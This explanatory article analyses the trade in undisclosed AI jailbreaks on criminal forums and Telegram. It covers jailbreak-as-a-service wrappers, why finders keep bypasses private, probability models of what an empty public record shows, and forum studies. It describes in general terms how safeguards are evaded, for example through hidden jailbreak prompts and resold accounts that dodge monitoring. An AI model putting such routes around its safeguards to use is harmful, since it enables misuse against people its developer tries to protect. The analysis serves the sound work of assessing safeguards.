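# Undisclosed AI jailbreaks in criminal forums and private markets

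## What an undisclosed jailbreak is and why someone would keep one

An undisclosed AI jailbreak is a working way past an AI model's safeguards that does not appear in the public record. The public record is what outsiders can learn about a model's flaws from research papers, the system cards developers publish with new models, incident databases, news stories and security companies' threat reports. Since 2023, a trade in jailbreaks, and in much else that is presented as jailbreaks, has grown on criminal forums and the messaging service Telegram. Its best-known brand is WormGPT. Other people find jailbreaks and keep them private without joining the trade. In both cases, the developer may never learn of the flaw, and people who rely on published findings to judge a model's safety won't learn of it either.

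### Safeguards and the ways past them

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, and developers layer several of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the model, screen requests and answers and block the exchange if either looks harmful. Anthropic also analyses past use for patterns of misuse, so it may later detect a harmful request that the other safeguards missed.

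A jailbreak is a way of using the model that gets past these layers, typically by putting a request in some unusual form. A universal jailbreak is one method that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests within that safety margin.

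These distinctions can matter in practice. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It put export controls on Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had tested the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore classed the jailbreak as minor. The company is not a neutral judge, but a comparison with what other models will do anyway is the right kind of evidence for how serious a jailbreak is.

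The following month Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A jailbreak scores higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of task it works on, the less effort it takes to turn into an attack, and the more easily an attacker could obtain it. In one worked example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

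### Four goods under one label

Sellers, journalists and security companies use "criminal AI" or "dark AI" for several quite different products, which fall into four groups. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by the security company Rapid7, lists most of these products.

- **Jailbreak prompts and tutorials.** The buyer gets a text or a set of instructions and applies it to the model personally. In March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a Russian-speaking criminal posted a tutorial on a forum with six methods for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus.
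- **Wrappers around a commercial model.** A wrapper is a chatbot with a brand of its own that passes requests to someone else's model, usually with hidden instructions added. If the instructions include a jailbreak, the customer needs no skill at all. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro, who publish as TrendAI, named this arrangement "jailbreak-as-a-service" in 2024.
- **Hosted uncensored models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it out of its developer's sight, and some people alter such models so that they do not refuse. The seller's contribution is the hosting. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, describes one such subscription, Luciferus, whose selling point was that it spared the buyer the trouble of jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.
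- **Resold or stolen accounts.** Here the buyer gets ordinary access to an ordinary model, through a login or an API key (the credential with which a program calls a model). Sophos, another security company, has watched brokers offer keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

Only the prompts and the wrappers can reveal a gap in a developer's safeguards. An uncensored model has no safeguards to defeat, so nobody can learn anything about the defences of Claude or Gemini from its sale. A stolen account makes bans less effective, because a ban falls on somebody else's name, but the buyer still gets the same refusals as any paying customer.

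Even a wrapper may contain no jailbreak. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 14 criminal services from 2023 and traced two to older OpenAI models that they counted as uncensored. The sellers had rebranded models that already refused little.

Advertisements make it harder to tell jailbreaks from uncensored models, and are a poor way to count jailbreaks, because sellers mislabel both. The seller of Xanthorox promised a private, self-hosted AI, which would make it an uncensored model, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that a chatbot called Kriminal was similarly reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a supposedly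 specialised hacking AI was an openly available Mistral model instructed to act as though it had no restrictions.

Even so, real jailbreaks seem to be central to the market. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, reviewed the trade at the end of 2025 and judged jailbreak-as-a-service to be its dominant form. They found no home-grown criminal models running on criminals' own hardware. They explain that training a competitive model is very expensive, and that the uncensored models anyone can download were weaker than the Gemini model they believed to be behind Xanthorox. A criminal who wants the best help therefore has to get it from a company that tries to block criminal use.

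### Degrees of secrecy

The most closely guarded jailbreaks are known only to the person who found them, and the only trace is in the developer's logs, where it may go unnoticed. Others circulate in a closed group, such as a few friends, a criminal crew or the paying members of a private channel. Each new member is another person who might resell the jailbreak, boast about it or report it to the developer.

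Forums are much less private than they look, because security companies read them. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records a post from 10 June 2026, one day after the release of Fable 5. In it, a member of a Russian-language forum claimed to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The tutorial on Claude Opus reached the press through researchers at Cato Networks, another security company. But such reports often establish only that somebody claims to have a jailbreak. People outside the forum may not know whether it works, or how much it works on.

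An undisclosed jailbreak may be unreported, meaning that nobody has told the developer about it, or confidential, meaning that the developer knows about it but has not made it public. The developer may learn of a confidential jailbreak from a researcher's private report or from its own testers. The difference matters a lot for safety because a developer can fix a jailbreak it knows about. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds apart because there is no public record of either.

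Anthropic's draft scale can underrate a jailbreak that a criminal keeps secret. A technique gets full marks for "discoverability" if it is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Zero is sensible when a trusted reporter has the technique. But the technique would also score zero if a criminal had spent months finding it, even though the criminal already has it. The draft lets graders raise a final score at their discretion, but they can only grade jailbreaks they know about.

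### What a finder can do

Someone who has found a working jailbreak can publish it, report it, sell it, use it or do nothing.

Publishing a jailbreak earns a reputation, which matters a lot among hackers and to anyone looking for work in security. But the developer may dispute the claim. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was no real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A bigger drawback is that publication shows the developer what to fix. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) read thousands of discussions on cybercrime forums. They found that members grew frustrated from late 2024 onwards because jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots had become hard to find and usually worked for a week or a few days. Members had turned to sharing jailbreaks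 for open-weight models, which they ran on their own machines. Those jailbreaks keep working because the models are "frozen in time" and nobody is in a position to update them, but the models are slower and generally much worse than the mainstream chatbots.

The figure of a week or a few days applies to jailbreaks that people share. A jailbreak presumably lasts longer if its finder keeps it private, which is the main reason to keep it secret.

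Someone who reports a jailbreak to the developer earns a reward if the developer runs a bounty programme. Reporting also gets the flaw fixed, which ends the jailbreak's usefulness about as thoroughly as publishing it would. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. If the programme's terms require silence, the finder also gives up public credit.

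Selling a jailbreak brings in money but raises the risk of exposure. By June, the forum member who wrote the Claude Opus tutorial had returned with a commercial product for probing computer systems, with the jailbreaks built in. Packaging them this way makes sense because the first buyer of a text prompt can copy it and undercut the seller, whereas a product lets customers pay to use the prompt without seeing it. The prompt may still be uncovered, as when Lin and colleagues inferred 52 hidden jailbreak prompts from chatbots on two public hosting platforms. Customer traffic also attracts attention, and Google disabled the accounts it could link to Xanthorox.

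Many sellers have no secret jailbreak to lose. In a post quoted by Hughes and colleagues, the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot complained about their press coverage and admitted that anybody could get the same results or better from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

Private use suits a finder who wants the model's help more than money or fame. It keeps the number of people who know about the jailbreak to a minimum, but the jailbreak still has to run on the developer's servers, which the developer monitors. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that malicious software that calls a commercial model while it runs stops working once the company notices and revokes the API key. A careful user might hide behind a reseller's account instead, but the reseller may then see the jailbreak. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service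 whose operator can see every prompt its customers send.

A person who finds a jailbreak can do nothing with it, which brings no gain and no risk. This is probably common among people who find one by accident and do not recognise it or do not care. The jailbreak stays out of the public record, just as it would if a criminal kept it secret.

The incentives are much clearer than how finders divide among these options. Hughes and colleagues concede that the people who get the most out of AI tools may have the least reason to post about it, but they think the forums offer so much prestige that real successes would show up there anyway. They were writing about AI-assisted coding in general. Finders have more reason to stay silent about a jailbreak than about a coding trick, because showing off a jailbreak can stop it from working.

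### The question this raises

In June 2026 Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It added that one would probably be found eventually, because it doubts that any developer can make a model perfectly resistant. The following month, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, which found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000.

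Results like these depend on the testers' budget and the subject they tested. A FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. "None found" means that particular people, who had limited time and money and were willing to publish what they found, did not find a jailbreak. Fourteen thousand dollars is not much for a criminal business, let alone a government. Someone could spend more than the testers, find a serious jailbreak and keep it secret, so the lack of a publicly known one does not show that none exists.

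## Theory: what silence shows when finders may not report

The absence of publicly reported jailbreaks is some evidence that a model is hard to break. It is good evidence if many capable people have searched for a serious jailbreak and would announce one if they found it, but much weaker if they would keep it to themselves. We can calculate how much weaker using elementary probability.

### A model of silence

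Let p be an outsider's probability, before looking at the public record, that a serious flaw exists, and let f be the probability that someone finds the flaw if it exists. The reporting rate, r, is the probability that the finder discloses it publicly. A confidential report to the developer doesn't count. The leak rate, k, is the probability that the flaw reaches the public record even though its finder kept it private, perhaps because a customer boasts about it.

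An existing flaw becomes public with probability

v = f(r + (1 − r)k).

Someone has to find it, and then either the finder discloses it or the finder keeps quiet and it leaks. If nothing becomes public, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the flaw exists all the same:

p(1 − v) / (p(1 − v) + 1 − p).

Suppose that half of all models have a serious flaw and that finders discover four in five of these flaws (p = 0.5, f = 0.8). Among 1,000 models, 500 have the flaw and finders discover it in 400. If they report 90% of what they find and nothing leaks, 360 flaws become public. That leaves 640 models with a clean record, of which 500 are sound and 140 are flawed, so the chance that a model with a clean record is flawed is about 0.22. The table gives the same calculation for lower reporting rates. Its last column gives the chance that somebody is secretly holding a flaw in such a model.

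| Reporting rate (r) | Leak rate (k) | Chance that an existing flaw becomes public (v) | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance that somebody secretly holds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

When finders report a fifth of their discoveries and nothing leaks, silence lowers the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.46. Leaks recover some of the information lost when finders don't report. The leak rate probably rises with the number of people who know the secret. If a seller has 20 customers and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the jailbreak, there is a 64% chance that it gets out. The theory can't establish how often this happens on criminal forums.

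The result also depends on the prior. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so a prior of 0.9 may be more accurate than 0.5. Silence then lowers the probability to 0.72 at the high reporting rate, and to 0.88 at the low rate without leaks.

An outsider can't work backwards from silence to the reporting rate, because poor searching has the same effect as poor reporting. If finders disclose everything but have only a 16% chance of finding the flaw, v is 0.16, as in the second row of the table. The chance that a flaw exists is again 0.46, but now nobody is secretly holding it. The public record is equally empty in both situations, though they are very different for anyone worried about misuse. *The difference between 0 breaches and 0+delta breaches* (2010) quotes a similar point by the security researcher Dan Geer, that a company with no failures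 can't tell whether it was lucky or spent too much on security. Geer's *Curves of Error* sets out a chain like the one here for ordinary software, in which some fraction of flaws create vulnerabilities, attackers exploit some fraction of those, and the rest of the world learns of some fraction of the exploits.

The model leaves out false reports. It treats whatever becomes public as true, which is generous to criminal forums.

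### When the best flaws are the least reported

Many people search the leading models, which should make a flaw more likely to be disclosed, but it can still stay secret if few finders report it. In an example with ten independent finders, each has a 20% chance of finding an existing flaw, and nothing leaks. If finders report 90% of the time, each has an 18% chance of both finding and disclosing the flaw, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. If they report 10% of the time, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The chance that at least one finds the flaw is 89% in both cases, so at the low reporting rate there is a 71% chance that someone has found it but nobody has disclosed it. At that rate, it would take nearly a hundred such finders to raise the chance of disclosure to 86%.

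This arithmetic assumes that the decision to report doesn't depend on the flaw. Suppose instead that finders report 90% of minor flaws and 10% of serious ones, and find equal numbers of each. The overall reporting rate would be 50%, and someone using that rate would calculate that ten finders expose a serious flaw 65% of the time, when the true figure is still 18%.

One reason to expect this pattern is that a jailbreak that unblocks more is worth more to a criminal, so its finder gives up more by disclosing it. But a bounty programme may pay more for severe flaws, and disclosing them brings more fame. Whether severe jailbreaks are reported more or less often than minor ones depends on whether the rewards for disclosure or for secrecy rise faster with severity, and the answer may well differ between a salaried researcher and a fraudster.

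Finders' decisions can also change together. All ten may stop reporting at once if a rich buyer appears. Suppose they are equally likely to all report at a 90% rate or all report at a 10% rate. The chance of disclosure is then 52%, compared with 65% if the ten decided independently at the average rate.

Discovery isn't independent either. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, a Cambridge dissertation, traced eight years of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and found that some kinds turned up in clusters. Nobody reported a flaw in CVS, one of its programs, for five years, and then people reported nine within a year. After someone showed publicly in September 1999 that format-string faults, a kind of programming mistake, were exploitable, finders reported nine of them in OpenBSD within a year. Ten people who have all read about the same new technique therefore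 act more like one finder than like ten independent ones. In the extreme case, where either all ten find the flaw or none does, even perfect reporting can't raise the chance of disclosure above 20%.

### How the record goes wrong

Under-reporting shortens the record and also changes the proportion of serious jailbreaks in it. If finders discover 100 minor jailbreaks and 20 serious ones, and report 90% of the minor and 10% of the serious, the record contains 90 minor jailbreaks and two serious ones. One in six of the discoveries was serious, compared with one in 46 in the record, so a reader might reasonably conclude that almost all jailbreaks are minor.

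Ordinary software offers a rough parallel. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers have used only about 1% of the flaws AI has found. A prompt fix can prevent a flaw from being exploited, and some exploitation goes unnoticed, so the low rate doesn't prove that most of the flaws are trivial.

Dates in the record are also unreliable, because they mark when a flaw became public. If a criminal uses a jailbreak for six months before it leaks, the record dates its discovery six months late and makes the model look secure during that time. A jailbreak kept secret until its model is retired may never enter the record. Long delays are normal in software even without deliberate secrecy. Among the flaws already present at the start of Ozment's study, the median time to discovery was at least 2.8 years. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions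 a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026. The public record doesn't show whether anyone else had found it earlier.

The record is also skewed because different finders notice different kinds of flaws. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares language models with Snyk's own code scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the flaws on the scanner's list that allow tampering with database queries, but only 8% of those involving missing limits on resources. Because the scanner supplied the reference list, the comparison can't show what the scanner missed. Still, a record compiled mostly by one kind of finder will include few of the flaws that finder tends to miss.

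Comparisons between products can mislead for a similar reason. OpenBSD 2.4 had the most known flaws for its size of any OpenBSD version, with 35.7 discoveries per million new or altered lines of code, compared with 7.3 overall. It introduced important encryption software, and Ozment suspects that this attracted extra attention from people looking for flaws. Similarly, a famous AI model with a generous bounty could have more published jailbreaks than an obscure model that is easier to break.

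Search effort can also change the total. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities that passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. AI systems had been finding flaws rapidly since April. Most of the increase presumably reflects better searching, since software is very unlikely to have become twice as flawed in a year.

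### The file drawer

Scientists have long worried about a similar gap in published research, because researchers tend to publish studies that find an effect and leave the rest unpublished. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the extreme case, in which the effects being studied don't exist. By the usual statistical standard, 5% of these studies will still find an effect by chance. If journals publish only those, every published finding is wrong, and the 95% of studies that correctly found no effect remain unpublished.

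Rosenthal's remedy was to calculate how many hidden failures it would take to undo a published result. Suppose ten published studies each report a result two standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold. Together they are strong evidence. It would take about 94 unpublished studies, averaging no effect, to bring the combined result back down to the threshold. If 94 hidden studies seem implausible, the result stands.

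The claim that a model has no serious jailbreak has no tolerance of this kind, because a single undisclosed one refutes it. Unlike scientists, whose hidden failures make effects look stronger than they are, criminals hide successes, which makes safeguards look stronger than they are. People who try to jailbreak a model and fail probably don't publish much either, so an outsider rarely knows how many have tried and can't estimate f with any confidence.

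Science has partly dealt with unreported results by having researchers register studies before they know the outcome. Jailbreak tests work similarly when the testers intend to publish whatever they find, as in FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models. The reporting rate for that group is then close to 1, and the main remaining uncertainty is the testers' skill and budget. A month without a reported jailbreak from such a group is therefore stronger evidence that none exists than a month without one from the internet at large.

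### Estimating what nobody has reported

Capture–recapture, a method borrowed from counting wild animals, can estimate how many flaws two separate searches both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in a model, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is 50. Together the teams found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

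In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains this with frogs in a pond, and recommends adding one to each of the three numbers first and subtracting one from the result, which gives 49 here. Geer's method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch and that the population does not change between the two catches. The first assumption cannot hold when some flaws are much harder to find than others, and the second fails if a developer fixes flaws between the two searches.

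The estimate is biased when teams withhold particular flaws, but not when they withhold flaws at random. If each team withheld a random half of its flaws, the lists would shrink to 15 and 10, with about three in common, and the estimate would still be 50, though with a much wider margin of error.

Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and each of two teams finds 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 26 flaws, 17 of which the other team also finds, so the estimated total is about 40 when the true total is 100. The estimate is too low because both teams found nearly all the easy flaws, and the large overlap makes it look as if they found nearly everything. If each team then publishes all of its easy flaws but only a tenth of its hard ones, the published lists have about 19 flaws each and 16 in common, and the estimate falls to 22. The two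 lists together contain 21 different flaws, so an outsider would conclude that only one was missing. These numbers would be the same if a broker held 50 of the hard flaws and sold them all privately.

Nothing in the result shows that it is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of the method on records of AI agents' actions, where he knew the true total. When three logs lost entries at random, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. He then made entries about a fifth more likely to disappear if they concerned actions that one of the logs couldn't record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but was barely wider than before. With a much stronger bias, it contained the true number about 91% of the time, but only because it had become nearly 50 times as wide. These were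 simulated losses in computer logs, and people withholding jailbreaks may follow other patterns. But a modest preference for withholding the best ones could be enough to make the estimate just as unreliable.

Errors in matching can instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, making the population look too large. The same mistake can happen with jailbreaks, since two prompts with different wording may exploit one weakness. If the teams in the first example matched only six of their 12 shared flaws, the estimate would rise from 50 to 100.

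### Attempts on software

Engineers have used capture–recapture on software since the early 1990s, mostly to estimate how many mistakes design reviews have missed. In 1993 Vander Wiel and Votta, whose work Geer summarises, simulated what happens when some mistakes are harder to find than others. They suggested sorting mistakes into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each. This works only if, in every group, at least two reviewers find some of the same mistakes. That condition may not hold for serious jailbreaks, because the published lists may have none in common.

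Geer wanted to know whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw helps if a product has six, but hardly matters if it has six thousand. In 2015 he knew of nobody who had applied capture–recapture to undiscovered zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know of or hasn't fixed. One obstacle he saw was that the most skilled finders "are not talking". He proposed hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target. This would also work for AI models, though it would measure only what hired teams can find.

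A related method needs only one series of searches. If a frog hunter removes 78 frogs on one day, and an equally long hunt a week later yields 57, the decline suggests that the pond originally held about 290. Geer thought that Ozment's work on OpenBSD was best understood this way. Ozment counted 58 discoveries of flaws that were there from the start in the first half of his study, and 39 in the second. The same formula would give a total of about 177 such flaws, with 80 still to find.

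Ozment made no such estimate, for good reasons. The discoveries came in clusters, and the decline was not statistically significant. Nobody had recorded how many people were searching or how hard, so discoveries could just as well have fallen because people lost interest. Independent finders did sometimes find the same flaw, but how often that happens belongs with the evidence on software exploits. The 27-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found was in the code for most of the period he studied.

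Two recent AI searches for flaws show why it is hard to estimate how many remain. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos had produced a list of about twenty bugs. Earlier, weaker AI tools had each led to more fixes because they came first and had easier bugs to find, so curl seems to be running out of bugs. In Firefox, by contrast, the later search led to more fixes. The browser's developers, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, fixed 22 security bugs after a search with Claude Opus 4.6 and then 271 after one with Mythos Preview. An estimate based on the first search would have been too low unless it anticipated a much better finder. The change was also abrupt. Only months earlier, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026),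 AI bug reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop".

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a different tool from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software millions of altered inputs to see what breaks. It treats each route that an input takes through the software as a species, and the number of species seen only once or twice as a clue to how many remain unseen. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs. After a day of fuzzing an image-processing library, Böhme had seen 95 routes exactly once in about 125 million inputs, so the estimated chance was about one in 1.3 million.

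Another formula, Chao1, estimates the number of species still missing by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. With 95 routes seen once and 42 seen twice, it gives about 107 missing routes. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 routes and caused no crashes. That estimate may be too low, because the figures after one day had implied a total of only about 5,200, fewer than the fuzzer went on to find.

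Böhme says his estimates cover only what the same fuzzer could discover with unlimited time. Even within that limit, they may be too optimistic. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which he co-wrote, found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn from their own results. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such estimates altogether. It argues that capture–recapture can't work for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the searches aren't statistically independent.

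The restriction to one finder matters even more for AI models. In *ARES* (2026), researchers used an automated system to attack a model, repaired the weaknesses it exposed, and attacked again. The rate at which the system found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, and they concluded that they had eliminated the vast majority of "discoverable" ones. It would be safer to limit that claim to vulnerabilities that this system could discover. An automated attacker may also come to rely on similar attacks. In the three runs that *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes, the attacks became 37% to 39% less varied while succeeding more often than at the start, though correcting for their length removed part of the drop in variety. If such a system finds few new vulnerabilities, it might only be because it has stopped trying new kinds of attack.

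The closest thing to Böhme's method for jailbreaks is in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which used 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict the probability that the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 further requests would get a bad answer. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the correct probability 72% of the time. This helps a developer estimate what a much larger number of similar requests will turn up. But the test requests and the later ones came from the same pool, so the forecasts don't cover requests that use a new technique someone has spent months developing in secret.

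## Studies of criminal forums

Criminal forums are an obvious place to look for unreported jailbreaks, because members boast, advertise and complain there, and researchers who archive the posts can search them years later. Hughes and colleagues have done the most extensive study, using CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years of discussion about cybercrime.

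### How the Cambridge researchers chose what to read

A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. The researchers kept the 97,895 started since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, and found 122 topics. Eleven were about AI, and none of these had more than 100 new threads in any month. The true numbers are higher, because the program often failed to place a thread in any topic. It left out 43.7% of the threads on six AI boards that the researchers checked on one site.

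Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model had labelled the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding" or "vibe hacking", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and lets AI write it. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

This sample suits a study of AI-assisted coding better than a search for jailbreaks. A classifier selected four-fifths of it. The classifier's instructions did not mention jailbreaks, and it labelled 97.3% of all the threads "other", probably including any that offered a jailbreak. The random draw was also small, at 300 threads. If 50 of the 97,895 threads had revealed a serious working jailbreak, the draw would have had about a 14% chance of including one. The 20,000 extra discussions greatly improve the odds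 if they were representative and the reader could recognise a serious jailbreak without testing it.

The researchers later extended the period to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The total grew by about 77,000 in seven months, after reaching 98,000 in the first three years, though changes to the archive may explain part of the increase. They read only 575 threads for this update, so their account of 2026 is based on much less evidence than their account of earlier years.

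### From criminal brands to jailbreaks

In 2023 and early 2024, many forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions. They asked for free access, speculated about the future and pasted conversations in which a chatbot talked about crime in general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products helped beginners learn hacking or write working tools, and many reviewers did not find them particularly useful. Discussion declined after early 2024, though sellers kept advertising new products until late that year.

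Members then talked more about jailbreaking the mainstream chatbots and, from late 2024, about how quickly those jailbreaks stopped working. Many said that the Chinese model DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than the American models. Forum advertising also reflects the move to models that people can run themselves. On three forums, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings that together named 61 uncensored models. Most promoted a ready-made application. In the rest, skilled members explained how to build one at home.

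By 2026, the jailbreaks that members shared for mainstream models had become more elaborate. One post from the second quarter described a procedure that required several steps and extra software, whereas pasting in a prompt had once been enough. Hughes and colleagues see the complaints about short-lived jailbreaks as compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to misuse AI on a large scale, but they don't think safeguards can deter a motivated attacker. The growing complexity is also a concern because a jailbreak that takes more work to find is presumably worth more, which gives its finder more reason to sell it or keep it private.

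### Forums that vet their members

The Cambridge sample comes from forums that anyone can join. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also studied forums that admit people only by invitation or after vetting. Their data came from Flare Systems, the security company where Paquette works. They asked Flare's AI search tool how people had discussed AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025, and got 12,707 threads. After reviewing machine-written summaries, they kept 163 threads from 21 forums, containing 2,264 messages. Two vetted forums supplied 73 of those threads.

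Jailbreaking accounted for 12.8% of the recorded themes, and specific criminal AI products for 16.4%. Members mentioned 27 such products, 21 of them only once or twice. They regarded DeepSeek as easy to jailbreak and Claude as hard. In May 2025 a member of a vetted forum wanted to buy a Claude jailbreak, and another replied that Claude's developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. Members also followed academic research. In July 2025 somebody posted a link to a jailbreaking paper released the month before.

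People on vetted forums therefore seem to have had much the same difficulties as people on open ones. That counts against the idea that the Cambridge researchers missed a plentiful supply of jailbreaks on vetted forums. But security companies read vetted forums too. Dupont and colleagues point out that members may withhold their most valuable knowledge to stay ahead of competitors or avoid police attention, so the threads may contain mostly common knowledge.

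Some of the 2,264 messages may come from undercover analysts, who have to post regularly to seem credible, but nobody knows how many. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could also flood forums with bogus AI products and plant stories about AI tools that exposed their users. If the police did this, a complaint about a useless chatbot would be weaker evidence that criminals lack good ones.

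*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines where people discuss AI on Dread, a large English-language forum. The researchers analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments in nine communities concerned with fraud, up to January 2026. AI came up often where members taught each other hacking and fraud techniques, but rarely where they discussed forging documents, exploiting banks or laundering money. The researchers interpret this as uneven adoption, but people carrying out a fraud may also have less reason to discuss their tools than people teaching one. Either way, much of the evidence comes from a small minority, since 8.8% of the accounts wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments.

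### What silence on a forum means

Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find new vulnerabilities or meaningfully improve malware. They think real gains would leave traces on the forums even if the most successful users kept quiet, partly because members seek prestige. Sellers would also advertise any repeatable method, and a secondary market in tools and guides would probably follow, as it has for earlier techniques. The researchers add that members do talk about AI where it helps them, for example in running social media bots and romance scams.

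That comparison is useful because it involves the same kinds of people on the same forums. It is less convincing for jailbreaks because they can stop working once they become public, whereas a scammer who explains how AI helps with messages mostly risks attracting competitors.

The Cambridge study also found that discussion of using AI to mass-produce web articles peaked early and then fell steadily. The researchers suggest that members had found methods that worked and no longer needed to discuss them. Discussion of Dark AI fell too, but probably not because the products worked, since many reviewers had been unimpressed by them. Earlier posts can therefore help explain why a discussion declined, but there would be none if someone had kept a jailbreak secret from the start.

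The argument about a secondary market works best for jailbreaks that people sell, because each customer is another person who could reveal them. If each person has a 5% risk of exposing a jailbreak, as in the earlier example, one with 60 buyers has a 95% chance of getting out, compared with 14% for one that three friends use for their own fraud. Silence on the forums is therefore good evidence that no jailbreak for a leading model is selling widely there, but little evidence about whether small groups are using one privately. One forum member made a similar point in 2023 about people who earn money from AI-generated influencers, writing that the successful minority "would never want to attract any attention to themselves".

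Hughes and colleagues mainly asked whether AI has transformed ordinary cybercrime, and they concluded that it hasn't. That conclusion could be right even if a few criminals had excellent jailbreaks, because a few people can't transform a whole economy. Those few would matter much more to someone assessing whether a model's safeguards work.

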